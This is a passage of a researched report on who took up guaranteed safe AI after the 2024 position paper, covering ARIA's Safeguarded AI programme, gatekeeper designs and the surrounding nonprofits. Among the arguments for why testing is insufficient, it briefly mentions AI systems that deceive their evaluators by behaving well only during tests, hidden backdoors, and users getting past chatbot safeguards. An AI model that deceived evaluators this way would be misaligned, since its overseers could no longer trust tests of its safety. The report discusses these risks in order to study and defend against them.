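# Who took up guaranteed safe AI after the 2024 position paper

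## What the 2024 paper proposed and what would count as taking it up

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of designs in which an AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee about its effects on the world. The guarantee may be a proof that the system always stays within stated limits, or an upper bound on the probability that it leaves them. The name comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper with seventeen authors. David Dalrymple, of the British research funder ARIA (the Advanced Research and Invention Agency), and Joar Skalse of Oxford led the drafting. Their co-authors included the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark and several specialists in formal verification. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification, rather than testing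 it on examples.

Several of the paper's authors had arrived at similar plans separately. Ben Goldhaber, who helped coordinate the paper, said in *Guaranteed Safe AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that they noticed the overlap around the time of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The paper is therefore closer to a joint platform than to a research result. It defines terms, ranks approaches and lists possible applications, from translating computer code to stabilising the climate. The authors say the basic architecture is not new and trace it to a program that Newell and Simon published in 1961.

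*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) had argued for a bolder version of the thesis the year before, claiming that mathematical proof is the one tool people can rely on against a machine smarter than they are. Such a machine may deceive its overseers, but it cannot prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. Even a proof that takes an enormous search to find is easy to check, and a checker for the Metamath library of formal mathematics takes only 300 lines of Python. An untrusted AI can therefore find the proofs, and people need to trust only the checker.

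They based a plan for much of society's infrastructure on this. Software would become "proof-carrying code", an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. Each program would come with a proof certificate, a mathematical object that shows a property holds and is much easier to check than to find. Secure hardware would run only programs that had one. DNA synthesisers, drones and chip factories would likewise need a proof before acting. They expected most programs in use to be ordinary code rather than neural networks. AI would have translated whatever the networks had learned into that code.

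Their argument that nothing weaker than proof is enough starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that holds in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reasoned that if a safety property of a finite computer has no proof, then there is some way to violate it, and a capable enough adversary may find it. This reasoning works for the computer as the axioms describe it, but the theorem cannot establish whether the axioms correctly describe the real computer, including its power supply and users.

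Dalrymple and colleagues kept the untrusted prover and the trusted checker but relaxed much of the rest. They set no requirements for how developers make the AI system, so an uninterpretable neural network qualifies if its outputs pass the check. They also accept bounds on probabilities where no outright proof is available, and even estimates that become exact only as computing time grows without limit.

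### Why the authors thought testing insufficient

Developers of large AI models rely mainly on evaluations, which put a set of test questions to a model, and on red-teaming, in which skilled people try to provoke it into misbehaving. These tests can prove that a problem exists, but passing them is only weak evidence that a model is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users found ways round its precautions within a day of release. Someone could also plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without the trigger, and a deceptive system might recognise a test and behave well until it ends.

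Long testing can support an estimate of a system's failure rate, but the estimate depends on conditions staying the same. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a safety driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles under those conditions. Once other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, the estimate may no longer hold. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding document of a British government programme on the same idea, adds that users wrap models in "scaffolding", software that calls a model repeatedly in complicated ways. There are even more possible scaffolds than possible questions, and no finite test set comes near covering them.

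The 2024 paper's main comparison is with bridges. About a quarter of those that engineers built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. The comparison makes the proposal look a little easier than it is, because a bridge stands still and carries loads that engineers can measure. The proposal keeps testing as the least demanding option in a portfolio of methods, but would require developers to supply proof once a system is dangerous enough.

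### The three components

Each design in the family combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable, often as a limit on the probability of harm. The verifier checks whether an action, or a whole system, meets the specification under the world model.

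The proposal includes a world model because safety usually concerns consequences. Some properties involve only a system's inputs and outputs, such as whether tiny changes to a picture change an image classifier's answer, and people can check these without a model of the outside world. But checking that nobody gets hurt requires some account of what happens after the system produces its output. The world model that provides this account is part of the checking apparatus and is separate from any model of the world the AI system may have formed internally. Ideally, people should be able to read and audit it.

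In the paper's formal version, a policy π turns the history of observations and actions into a probability distribution over next actions. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next. A specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and model a number between 0 and 1, and the verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m). The system qualifies if the result falls in a permissible range. For example, ψ might be the probability of a chemical spill within a year, and the permissible range might be everything below one in a million.

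The model returns a set of distributions rather than one because it must represent two kinds of uncertainty. It can assign probabilities to some things, such as equipment failure. For others, above all human behaviour, it may only be able to list what could happen, and the verifier must then confirm that the specification holds in every listed case. The aim is a sound overapproximation, meaning a model that may include behaviour that never occurs but leaves out none that can. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence by one of the co-authors, gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will be below 50, which is vague about the exact value but can still be entirely correct.

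Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. Level 0 on every scale means the component is not used.

| Component | Scale | Near the bottom (level 1) | At the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0 to 5 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect | No model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification | 0 to 7 | Human judges go by their intuitions | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in all contexts |
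| Verifier | 0 to 10 | Ad hoc tests | A sound bound on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The top of a scale is not always a sensible target. Nobody has an encoding of everything people want, but designers of automatic controllers routinely write rules by hand for limited properties, which is level 3. On the world-model scale, the second-highest level is for models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical law, and the level below that is for causal models that human experts have fully audited. A single system can mix levels, modelling its sensors with nearly the rigour of physics and the people around it more loosely.

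"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" does set a threshold on the verifier scale, where strong guarantees require level 8, 9 or 10. Levels 1 to 5 are forms of testing, up to automated tools that search a system's internal states for problems. At levels 6 and 7, the search would cover every possibility if it ran forever. From level 8, the verifier also bounds how much remains uncovered when it stops. This wide range of levels makes uptake harder to judge, because a project can share the paper's architecture and vocabulary while its components rank low on the scales.

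### The gatekeeper, with a worked example

Dalrymple calls the whole arrangement a gatekeeper. It stands between a powerful AI and the world and lets through only verified outputs. The AI proposes an action, a plan or a complete controller. The verifier uses the world model to work out what the proposal could lead to and compares that with the specification. If the proposal passes, it goes ahead, ideally with a certificate that a small, separate program can check. If it fails, a simpler backup controller takes over, because just switching off the controller could be dangerous, as it would be in a moving car.

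Take a tank whose level must stay between 0 and 10. At each step the level changes by the controller's input u plus a disturbance d, which the world model places between −1 and 1:

new level = old level + u + d, with −1 ≤ d ≤ 1

Suppose the level is 8 and the controller proposes u = +1. The new level will be between 8 and 10, which is within the limits, so the gatekeeper accepts the input. If the controller proposes u = +2, the range is 9 to 11, so the gatekeeper rejects it, even though the tank might well not have overflowed. The proof consists entirely of this arithmetic, and in general an input passes exactly when the old level plus u is between 1 and 9.

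Looking one step ahead suffices here only if the controller can also drain the tank. From a level of 10, any input between −9 and −1 is safe, but a controller that could only add water would have no safe move left. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues had already addressed this problem in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). They built a "shield" that blocks unsafe actions by a controller that learns from trial and error. One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. Their method treats safety as a game between controller and environment, with 602 states in this case, and finds the moves from which the controller can always stay safe. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow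 with nothing running out could add 6 litres.

Suppose the true disturbance in the first tank is 3. The gatekeeper has accepted +1 at level 8, so the level ends at 8 + 1 + 3 = 12 and the tank overflows, although the proof was valid. The proof established only that the level stays within its limits if disturbances stay between −1 and 1. Alshiekh and colleagues proved the same about their shields, which can let a violation through only after the environment has done something the model excluded. A better verifier would not have helped, because a proof that anyone can read and check already belongs at level 10, the top of the verifier scale.

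A more cautious model would have helped, but it would also have ruled out more inputs. If the model allows for disturbances from −3 to 3, the gatekeeper at level 8 rejects +1 and accepts only inputs between −5 and −1. If it allows for disturbances of more than 5 in either direction, no input passes at any level, and the tank is useless. Much of the later argument over whether anyone can model the open world is about whether a model can cover enough disturbances to be safe and still leave the system usable.

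The guarantee can also quantify doubt about the model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe over n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, that minimum is about 90 per cent over 100 steps and 37 per cent over 1,000. Partly for this reason, they suggest verifying a system for a limited period, after which it must pass again or shut down. They also want a monitor that compares incoming observations with the model while the system runs. In the tank example, a monitor would detect a disturbance of 3, but only as the water overflowed.

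### Five degrees of uptake

A proposal this broad can attract interest in very different ways. Five degrees of uptake, in rising order of commitment, are worth keeping apart:

1. Discussing the framework. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) has a short passage on "guaranteed safety by design" that cites Dalrymple and his co-authors.
2. Funding it. The British programme had £59 million behind it, according to ARIA's *Backed by £59m, this programme aims to develop the safety standards*.
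3. Building one component, such as a language for writing world models or a faster proof checker.
4. Running all three components together in a bounded domain, such as a tank or a power grid, where engineers can list in advance what may happen.
5. Making the framework a condition for deploying a general-purpose model, so that a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) would release nothing that had not passed.

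The last of these was the proposal's ultimate aim. Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should bear the burden of demonstrating safety, and Tegmark and Omohundro compared the regime they wanted to the approval of new drugs. That aim is also a long way from a working demonstration in a bounded domain. A general chatbot is open-ended, meaning that nobody has fixed its tasks and surroundings in advance, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a robust ban on "harmful" advice would need a very detailed world model.

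Resemblance to the design is weak evidence of uptake, because the 2017 shields already combined a model, a specification and a means of enforcing it. A similar controller from 2025 may derive entirely from that earlier work, unless its builders cite the guaranteed safe AI framework or took money from a programme based on it.

Proofs about ordinary software can cause a different confusion, because some need no model of the outside world. A sorting program is correct if its output contains the same items as its input, in order, so a verifier has to consider only the program's inputs and outputs. One of the paper's own examples is using AI to translate programs from C into Rust. For the world model in that example, the paper lists only constraints on the program's inputs and a threat model, which describes what an attacker can and cannot do.

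Even the proof of seL4 depends on some assumptions about the physical world. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system, with a machine-checked proof of correctness. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind that proof: the hardware works and nobody has tampered with it, about 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, and no attached device overwrites the kernel's memory. The proof that secrets do not leak covers only the channels in the model, and the developers know that it leaves out timing. If one of these assumptions is wrong, the guarantee can fail for the kernel as it did for the tank under the disturbance of 3. But the assumptions fit on a page, and an engineer can go through them one at a time.

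No such page exists for a cyber-physical system, in which software controls physical equipment or processes. A world model for a power grid has to cover demand, weather, equipment failures and the grid's operators. In *Safeguarded AI*, the British programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann expects that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust will come to depend mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Rapid progress in proving software correct is therefore good evidence about verifiers, the third degree of uptake, but very little evidence about whether anyone can write the world models that the rest of the proposal depends on.

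## The British government programme, 2024 to 2026

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is the largest single investment in guaranteed safe AI. Parliament created ARIA to fund research at the edge of what is possible, and the agency lets directors change their programmes while they are running. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, published its founding thesis in February 2024. The Next Web (2024) reported the launch that April, and ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) put the budget at £59 million over four years.

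The programme is therefore slightly older than the position paper of May 2024, and some of the same people worked on both. Dalrymple's co-authors on the paper included Nora Ammann, who succeeded him as programme director, and Alessandro Abate of Oxford, who leads one of the programme's theory projects. ARIA's funding shows that a public body was willing to pay for the idea, but it is weaker evidence that the paper persuaded anyone who was not already working on the idea.

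### A gatekeeper and an agreement to use it

In the founding thesis, Dalrymple planned to use frontier AI to build both the controller and the system for checking it. Some copies of a frontier model, at roughly human level, would help specialists write a world model and a safety specification, and people would review every change. Other copies, which could be far more capable, would search for proofs that a controller met the specification. Special training would turn another copy into the controller and make such proofs easier to find. His sample specification sets a limit of one in 10,000 on the probability that the controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

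Dalrymple wanted the programme to end with a working demonstration in at least one narrow domain. The AI system would have to beat existing operations on both performance and robustness, in an application worth billions of pounds if fully deployed. Electricity was an obvious candidate, since balancing Britain's grid had cost £7 billion in 2022/3. He looked for domains where scientists already understood the main processes and where small errors in the starting data would not ruin a forecast. The difficulty was supposed to come from the number of parts involved. Even a complete success would therefore not have shown whether anyone can write a world model for an open-ended system such as a chatbot.

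Dalrymple also hoped the demonstration would lead to a global scientific consensus that people could use frontier AI exclusively inside systems with quantitative guarantees, and that such systems could eventually defend humanity against "rogue" AIs. Scientists would have to believe that this would take less than 15 years and yield more than 5 per cent of the economic value of unconstrained AI along the way. Rival governments and companies might then agree to take the slower path.

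He backed this up with a simple game-theoretic model. He assumed that the players currently expected the safer path to take 30 years and to yield 3 per cent of the profits of unconstrained AI. On those terms they are in deadlock, because none of them wants even mutual restraint. A successful programme would shift their expectations to 13 years and 6 per cent. That would put them in a stag hunt, in which restraint is each player's best choice as long as the others also hold back. The model is rough and its figures are assumptions, but it explains why a government trying to prevent catastrophe would pay for a better grid controller.

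In a revision later in 2024, Dalrymple added practical steps towards international cooperation, such as joint workshops, exchange visits and agreements to share information. He also relaxed the requirements for the machine-learning work to allow verifiers from level 7 of the position paper's scale, one level below the paper's threshold for strong guarantees.

### Where the money was to go

Dalrymple divided the programme into three technical areas and gave each of them a sceptical claim to refute.

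| Technical area | Claim to refute | Money on offer | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scaffolding: theory | Nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world | £3.5m in the first call | 22 projects |
| 1. Scaffolding: software platform and user interfaces | As above | £14.2m | 3 to 6 sought |
| 1. Scaffolding: social and legal questions | As above | £3.4m, with £1m more planned | 6 |
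| 2. Machine learning | AI that provably meets a specification would not be competitive | £18m | 1 organisation sought |
| 3. Applications | Nobody would use such systems even if they worked | £5.4m for the first phase | 9 |

The theory teams had to define a common language for world models, specifications, neural controllers and proof certificates. ARIA wanted a single document about as long as a dissertation. Software developers would then turn the language into a professional platform. ARIA's call of February 2025 gave them 27 to 30 months, with a decision after the first year on whether each team should continue. ARIA told applicants that it would not fund work on notions of AI safety that lacked formal quantitative guarantees.

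ARIA (2024) set aside the smaller sum for economists, lawyers and other social scientists, because a proof that a risk stays below a limit does not settle who should set that limit. It chose six teams, including one that studies how to combine many people's safety preferences and another that works on AI systems that follow the law. Funds for Companies, a site that lists grants, put the initial funding for the applications at £5.4 million. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) lists the nine winning teams. In a second phase, ARIA planned to narrow the field to two to four application areas by July 2026. The teams in those areas would then deliver deployable products or pilot deployments by the end of 2027.

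### The machine-learning organisation

The largest award was for a single organisation that would do all the machine-learning work. Dalrymple wanted the work in one place for security. A method for making AI satisfy any given specification would also help people with harmful specifications, so the organisation would keep its model weights and most of its ideas secret.

ARIA (2025) first offered up to five teams funding for three and a half months to write full proposals. The final call, in June 2025, was also open to other teams. The winner had to be a British non-profit with first-rate security and a board whose only mission was to serve humanity and society. For-profit companies and universities could take part only by setting up a separate non-profit. Applicants also needed conditional promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders. Proposals were due on 1 October 2025, and work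 would start at the beginning of 2026.

ARIA stopped the competition without choosing anyone. Dalrymple explained why in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, confirmed the trend. He now thought general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the abilities that the organisation was supposed to develop. Shortly before the deadline, he told colleagues he would more likely than not select "zero successful teams". ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once, and its chief executive agreed.

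A shortage of strong applicants could also have led to that prediction. In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple said he was still trying to work out whether Britain could attract good enough participants for this part of the programme. In the interview, he attributed the decision to the falling value of the work and did not discuss the quality of the teams, so an outsider cannot tell how much their quality mattered.

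ARIA moved the £18 million to the tooling teams, which had been building tools for proving things about the control of physical systems. It broadened their task to include software, hardware and groups of AI agents whose work people need to audit. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

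He also hoped that frontier developers would train their models on the tools. A model that has to produce a valid proof gets feedback that is harder to cheat than a set of tests, because the proof must cover every case. Developers had a much easier role than in the 2024 plan, because they could use ARIA's free software to improve their products without accepting limits on what they deployed.

### Applications and leadership

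In early 2026 ARIA also dropped the second phase of cyber-physical applications. Dalrymple had wanted to demonstrate a way of deploying AI that carried far less risk than a general-purpose chat service, but such an alternative can contain the risk only if dangerous models are not available to everyone anyway. ARIA said that the rapid advance of frontier AI had falsified its hypothesis that developers might not release high-risk models openly. The agency had stopped believing that demonstrating a safely controlled power grid would reduce the risks from AI by much. Dalrymple gave a different reason for ending the machine-learning competition, which was that general models would soon supply most of what he had meant to pay for. Nobody at ARIA made that argument about the power grid.

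The nine existing application teams kept their funding until their projects were due to end, and ARIA considered extensions for a few that had made exceptional progress.

Around the same time, Dalrymple gave up the directorship and became the programme's technical adviser. ARIA said this was his own decision, made after he had launched the programme and established its technical foundations, and gave no other reason. Ammann had been the programme's technical specialist since before the launch and, according to ARIA, had effectively been running it alongside him. The tooling teams kept their contracts, money and objectives. By then ARIA had a new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, who had earlier led the HACMS programme at DARPA, the American defence research agency. HACMS had shown that formally verified software could withstand sustained attacks by professional testers, even on a manned helicopter.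 Dalrymple had already cited it as a precedent when he proposed the firewall.

Cybersecurity then became the programme's main application. ARIA (2026) called for teams to build security-critical components with machine-checked proofs, and for a separate team to attack them. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an essay from inside the agency, reported in June that £20 million was on offer. By December ARIA was backing eight projects with £22 million, about four times what it had offered for the first phase of cyber-physical work, and was still accepting proposals on a rolling basis.

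The £22 million, the £18 million for tooling and the sums offered in the earlier calls for scaffolding and applications total about £66 million, but ARIA still describes the programme as backed by £59 million. Presumably ARIA did not spend everything it offered in the earlier calls, or some of the money is counted twice.

### The two theses compared

Ammann made the change of direction official in a new thesis in May 2026. She gives two reasons for it: the speed of AI progress, and her view that a "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow" has "become less likely". The programme would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient.

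| | 2024 thesis | 2026 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Consensus on using frontier AI only inside systems with guarantees | Greater resilience through verified software, hardware and infrastructure |
| Modelling language | One foundation on which experts can combine many types of model | Kept |
| Safety specifications | Limits on probabilities, including comparisons with doing nothing | Kept |
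| Proof certificates | Many existing types in one system | Kept, with a larger role for certificates that neural networks learn |
| Specialised machine learning | A single secure organisation | Given up, with general-purpose models to do the work |
| Cyber-physical control | The central demonstration | Postponed until the tools mature |
| First application | Grids, supply chains, clinical trials or similar | Cybersecurity |

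The mathematical core has hardly changed. Both directors want a language that can handle continuous as well as discrete quantities, and unknown as well as known probabilities. Both pair an untrusted prover with a trusted checker. Ammann also keeps Dalrymple's comparison between what happens under the AI controller and what would have happened if the controller had done nothing.

Resilience was also already a goal in 2024, when Dalrymple expected it to follow from the spread of well-controlled infrastructure and valued it as a defence against rogue AIs. But the proofs now protect against dangerous AI in a different way. Under the first thesis, a powerful AI would affect the world only through a gatekeeper. Under the second, AI agents produce verified software and equipment that should withstand attacks, including attacks by AI systems that have no gatekeeper. A bank with a verified firewall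 is safer whether or not any developer accepts the framework. The new plan is much easier to carry out because it needs no agreement between rivals, but it protects people only against harms that come through verified systems.

Ammann's list of applications puts cybersecurity first, but further down it still includes something close to the gatekeeper. This design has a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a proof that covers all three together. It could be used in energy, transport and medical devices, among other areas. Ammann leaves open whether to hold another call for applications in 2027, when the programme ends. She still hopes that working systems with quantitative guarantees will change what experts believe is achievable. This keeps only a small part of the original consensus, because people can believe that guarantees are achievable without agreeing to require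 them.

One of Ammann's open questions is whether the programme should assume that frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". This question would have mattered less under the first plan. The checker can reject an AI agent's bad proofs, but agents also help to write the models and specifications, and Ammann thinks the amount of help they can give depends on their reliability and alignment.

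### Was the cancelled work still needed?

ARIA's explanation is convincing for some of the machine-learning organisation's planned work. One of its tasks was to train models to search for proofs, and general-purpose models have since become very good at this and much better at programming. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that would have taken a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. A new non-profit with £18 million and two years would have had trouble keeping up with the companies that build such models.

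But the organisation was also supposed to produce evidence, at least in simulation, that a learned controller with a proven limit on its failures could outperform controllers without one. Critics doubted this, and more capable models do not settle the question until somebody uses them to run the comparison. The second phase of applications would have tested whether any organisation would use such a system in practice, which was also in doubt.

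The programme has therefore not attempted its central demonstration at the scale it planned. ARIA cancelled the two parts whose failure would have been clearest, because people could have checked whether a controller beat the existing one and whether a grid operator adopted it. Failure is much harder to judge for a modelling language. The cybersecurity projects do face a hard test, because another team will try to break into what they build, but passing it would be little evidence that anyone can model a power grid.

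No team built the full system and found that it did not work, so the cancellations are not a negative result. ARIA also deliberately lets directors abandon plans quickly, so a cancellation there is weaker evidence about a project's merits than it would be at an agency that almost always finishes what it starts. ARIA may well have been right to stop funding the machine-learning organisation, even though the claim that the organisation was meant to test remains open.

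The strategic part of the first thesis has fared worse. Dalrymple's own model assumed that even after a successful programme, the safer path would take another 10 years or more. The faster ordinary AI improves, the less likely its developers are to wait that long. So the progress that made proofs easier to produce also weakened the case for an agreement to rely on them, and ARIA conceded this by changing the programme's purpose.

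This section relies mostly on ARIA's own account. A funder's documents are reliable about what it offered, requested and cancelled, but less so about its motives, because the people who made the decisions also wrote the explanations. The documents also show little about how far the researchers have adopted the framework. The titles of the theory projects mention string diagrams, Petri nets and categorical probability, all established fields, and some of these researchers might have done similar work with other funding. Judging the quality of the resulting theorems and prototypes would require examining them directly.

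### The tools in late 2026

The tooling teams gained most from the changes, but they had not yet published the common language that the rest of the platform needs. In August 2026 ARIA listed 15 of the 22 theory projects as active and 7 as closed, possibly because those seven grants had ended. Under the June 2025 schedule, the theory teams were to give the software developers a full specification of the language in September 2026. That month ARIA's *Funded projects* still described the definition as future work for the teams.

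Meanwhile the plans for the platform have grown. In early 2025 ARIA wanted a system that would store world models and specifications, track changes to them and check several types of proof. Ammann now wants one that large numbers of AI agents can use at once. Each agent would work on its own copy of a shared database, which would accept a new theorem only with a valid proof. The platform would store programs and proofs as structured objects, so that it could merge two agents' changes by meaning and trace any conflict to the rule that one of them had broken. She compares the ambition to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, the theory behind SQL databases.

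Under the 2025 schedule, the developers would finish in August or September 2027 and then hand the code over to the machine-learning organisation for maintenance, but ARIA never created that organisation. Ammann lists who will maintain and govern the tools after 2027 among the programme's unanswered questions.

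## Nonprofits, workshops and standing in the wider field

The organisations outside government that took up guaranteed safe AI were small, and most had ties to the paper's authors from the start. None had the money to build a gatekeeper. They made tools for writing specifications, ran workshops and seminars, and published a newsletter. Between November 2025 and February 2026, two of the most active moved from guarantees about an AI system's effects to secure software, as ARIA later did in its May 2026 thesis.

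### Atlas Computing and the Topos Institute

Evan Miyazono set up Atlas Computing, an American nonprofit, in October 2023, a few months before Dalrymple published his founding thesis. The two had worked closely together at Protocol Labs, a technology company. In its founding statement, Atlas Computing promised to create an "ecosystem" around the ARIA programme. It had two staff, no office and nearly $1 million, which came mainly from Protocol Labs and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a charitable grantmaker, with none from ARIA.

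Atlas wanted to find users for the architecture before ARIA's technology was ready. It planned simple tools in which AI helps people write a specification and a conventional program checks results against it. Miyazono hoped that government departments would use such tools to speed up their review work, and would then be quicker to adopt ARIA's more ambitious results when the programme ended. If the programme achieved little, people would still have better ways to check what AI systems produce.

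Atlas began with two projects. The first was a set of AI tools for extracting specifications from old code or plain English and generating matching programs and proofs. The second was a contest to forecast whether chemicals are toxic, modelled on CASP, the long-running competition to predict protein structures. Atlas hoped the contest would show that people can write an objective specification language for physical systems. The contest was therefore closer than the tools to the hardest part of the 2024 paper, the world model.

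Atlas found a major funder for the software project in Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. Its grant page, *Evan Miyazono*, describes a tool that will generate, review and validate formal specifications for computer code. Atlas seems to have dropped the toxicity contest. Miyazono (2026), in *Atlas Computing updates*, mentions neither the contest nor guaranteed safe AI. His new strategy is to find neglected problems on the way to an "AI Resilient future" and set up organisations to solve them. He starts with a list of about 20 challenges in cybersecurity and others in areas such as biosecurity. Atlas also helps run CSLib, a library of basic computer science in the proof language Lean, and a project to formalise Amazon's code for arithmetic on very large numbers.

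Unlike most of these groups, Atlas Computing publishes its accounts. By spring 2026 it had raised $2.07 million through these accounts, less than a thirtieth of ARIA's budget, and spent $1.90 million. The remaining $167,000 would last about five months at its estimated annual budget of $423,000. Schmidt Sciences had given $300,000, Protocol Labs $250,000 and Amazon $75,000. Nearly two-thirds of the money came through charities that mainly pass on other people's gifts, so the accounts do not list the original donors. The accounts still include a project to "advance the state of the guaranteed safe AI architecture", but nobody had contributed to it directly.

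The Topos Institute, a nonprofit that uses category theory to model complex systems, worked on problems more central to the framework. Atlas recruited it to help define the first problems in scaling up formal methods. In September 2024 the newsletter Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI (2024) advertised jobs at Topos and described two postdoctoral posts at Oxford on world modelling and the foundations of writing specifications for the British programme. Topos researchers also won theory grants from ARIA, so treating the institute as a separate case of uptake would partly count the same money twice.

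### Workshops and the people at them

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, held a one-day meeting in April 2024 for the scientists whose separate plans had converged. Its page on the *Guaranteed Safe AI Workshop* describes the position paper as the result, but the paper appeared weeks later, so much of it was probably written beforehand. FAR.AI's role was more to host the discussion than to adopt the framework. Its *Past Events* page lists a series of general alignment workshops, including one in Seoul in July 2026, and its co-founder Adam Gleave has published criticism of the framework.

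The Guaranteed Safe AI Summit, held over two days in San Francisco in March 2025, was the largest gathering under the framework's name. Researchers, funders and people from industry met to identify obstacles to the approach. The Beneficial AI Foundation, a nonprofit Tegmark works with, funded the summit. The foundation's main contribution to the research is a benchmark for AI-written software with proofs.

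Seven of the summit's nine named speakers were authors of the 2024 paper: Bengio, Russell, Tegmark, Omohundro, Dalrymple, Clark Barrett and Sanjit Seshia. The other two were the computer scientists Luke Ong and Dawn Song. Ammann and Goldhaber, also authors, organised the event with Miyazono. The summit shows that these authors were still committed ten months after publication, and that a donor thought the subject worth a conference. It is poor evidence that the idea had spread, because the authors would have come whether or not it had.

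Some meetings had similar names but different subjects. In spring 2025 the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley and IVADO, a Canadian AI research consortium, held a workshop called "Safety-Guaranteed LLMs". The announcement, IVADO's *Safety-Guaranteed LLMs*, lists Bayesian and reinforcement-learning approaches to safety, general theories of alignment and case studies. IVADO's *Ensuring the Future of Safe AI* (2025), published afterwards, describes the aim as keeping superintelligent language models safe, ethical and aligned with human values. A researcher could agree with every speaker without accepting that an AI system's actions should have to pass a verifier. Still, the workshop shows that a leading institute for theoretical computer science considered guarantees for language models a respectable topic.

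Academics could also take up the subject without going through ARIA or the paper's authors. The National Science Foundation, the main American funder of basic research, held a workshop on the science of safe AI. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Durrett and colleagues, 2025) presents the results. None of the report's five authors had signed the 2024 paper, and at least three of them (Rajeev Alur, Hadas Kress-Gazit and Corina Păsăreanu) are established researchers in formal methods. The workshop is better evidence of independent interest than the San Francisco summit, although its subject was much broader than a single framework.

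Grants brought in more formal-methods academics than meetings did. ARIA's 22 theory projects are by far the largest group, and their researchers included both newcomers and people already involved, such as Abate. Projects are easier to count than people, because a single grant may pay for a professor's time, several postdocs or both.

### The seminars

The most regular activity has been an online seminar series, which Orpheus Lummis started in April 2024 as the "Provable AI Safety Seminars". According to Horizon Events' *Announcing the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars*, the organisers then renamed the series after the new paper because that name better suited the breadth of the research. The series now belongs to Horizon Omega, a Canadian nonprofit that Lummis founded.

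Volunteers ran Horizon Omega in 2025. Its *HΩ 2025 Review* lists six talks that year in the nominally monthly series, with 249 registrations in total and 289 subscribers. The topics included planning software that keeps language-model agents safe, learning systems that ask for help before doing something irreversible, and AI that writes code without "hallucinations". Two of the six speakers, Tan Zhi-Xuan and Barrett, co-wrote the paper. Two more, Benjamin Plaut and Agustín Martinez Suñé, worked in research groups that Russell and Abate lead. The other two, a mathematician and a pseudonymous independent researcher, came from outside the authors' circle.

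Attendance figures for the series vary greatly depending on what the organisers counted. Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars' *Bayesian oracles and safety bounds*, the event page for a talk by Bengio, shows that 98 people "went". But in Manifund's *Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars 2026*, a crowdfunding request, Lummis put the usual live audience at 15 to 25, with 80 to 200 views of the recording over the next 90 days. The event pages therefore probably count everyone who registered. Even an exact count would reveal little about adoption, because critics, students and curious engineers also attend, and attending a talk doesn't commit anyone to building anything.

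Very little money has gone into the series. The Long-Term Future Fund, another charitable grantmaker, gave $6,000 in 2024 to cover six months. Lummis asked for $10,000 to guarantee a talk every month in 2026, or $30,000 to add a second organiser, networking events, an online library of papers and a structured debate. He had already promised the library and the debate for 2025 in *Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars 2024 review*. After almost two years, the series still had no public debate between supporters and critics, which would have been more informative than another talk by a supporter.

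Horizon Omega secured funding for the 2026 seminars but not for its other projects. The Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars page *Formal Guarantees for Frontier AI* advertises a talk by Gagandeep Singh of the University of Illinois and lists 54 people as having gone. The page gives no year, but the talk probably took place in 2026, since it isn't on the 2025 list. Singh argues against a common view that formal verification is too rigid and complex for language models and AI agents. Horizon Omega kept closer to the framework's original name and purpose than any other group outside government.

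### The newsletter that changed its name

In July 2024, Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI safety, started Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI, a newsletter of papers, jobs and funding news. Dougherty also posted it on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work, but it drew little response there. The four editions from October 2024 to April 2025 each received between 6 and 17 points from readers' votes, and they drew one comment in total.

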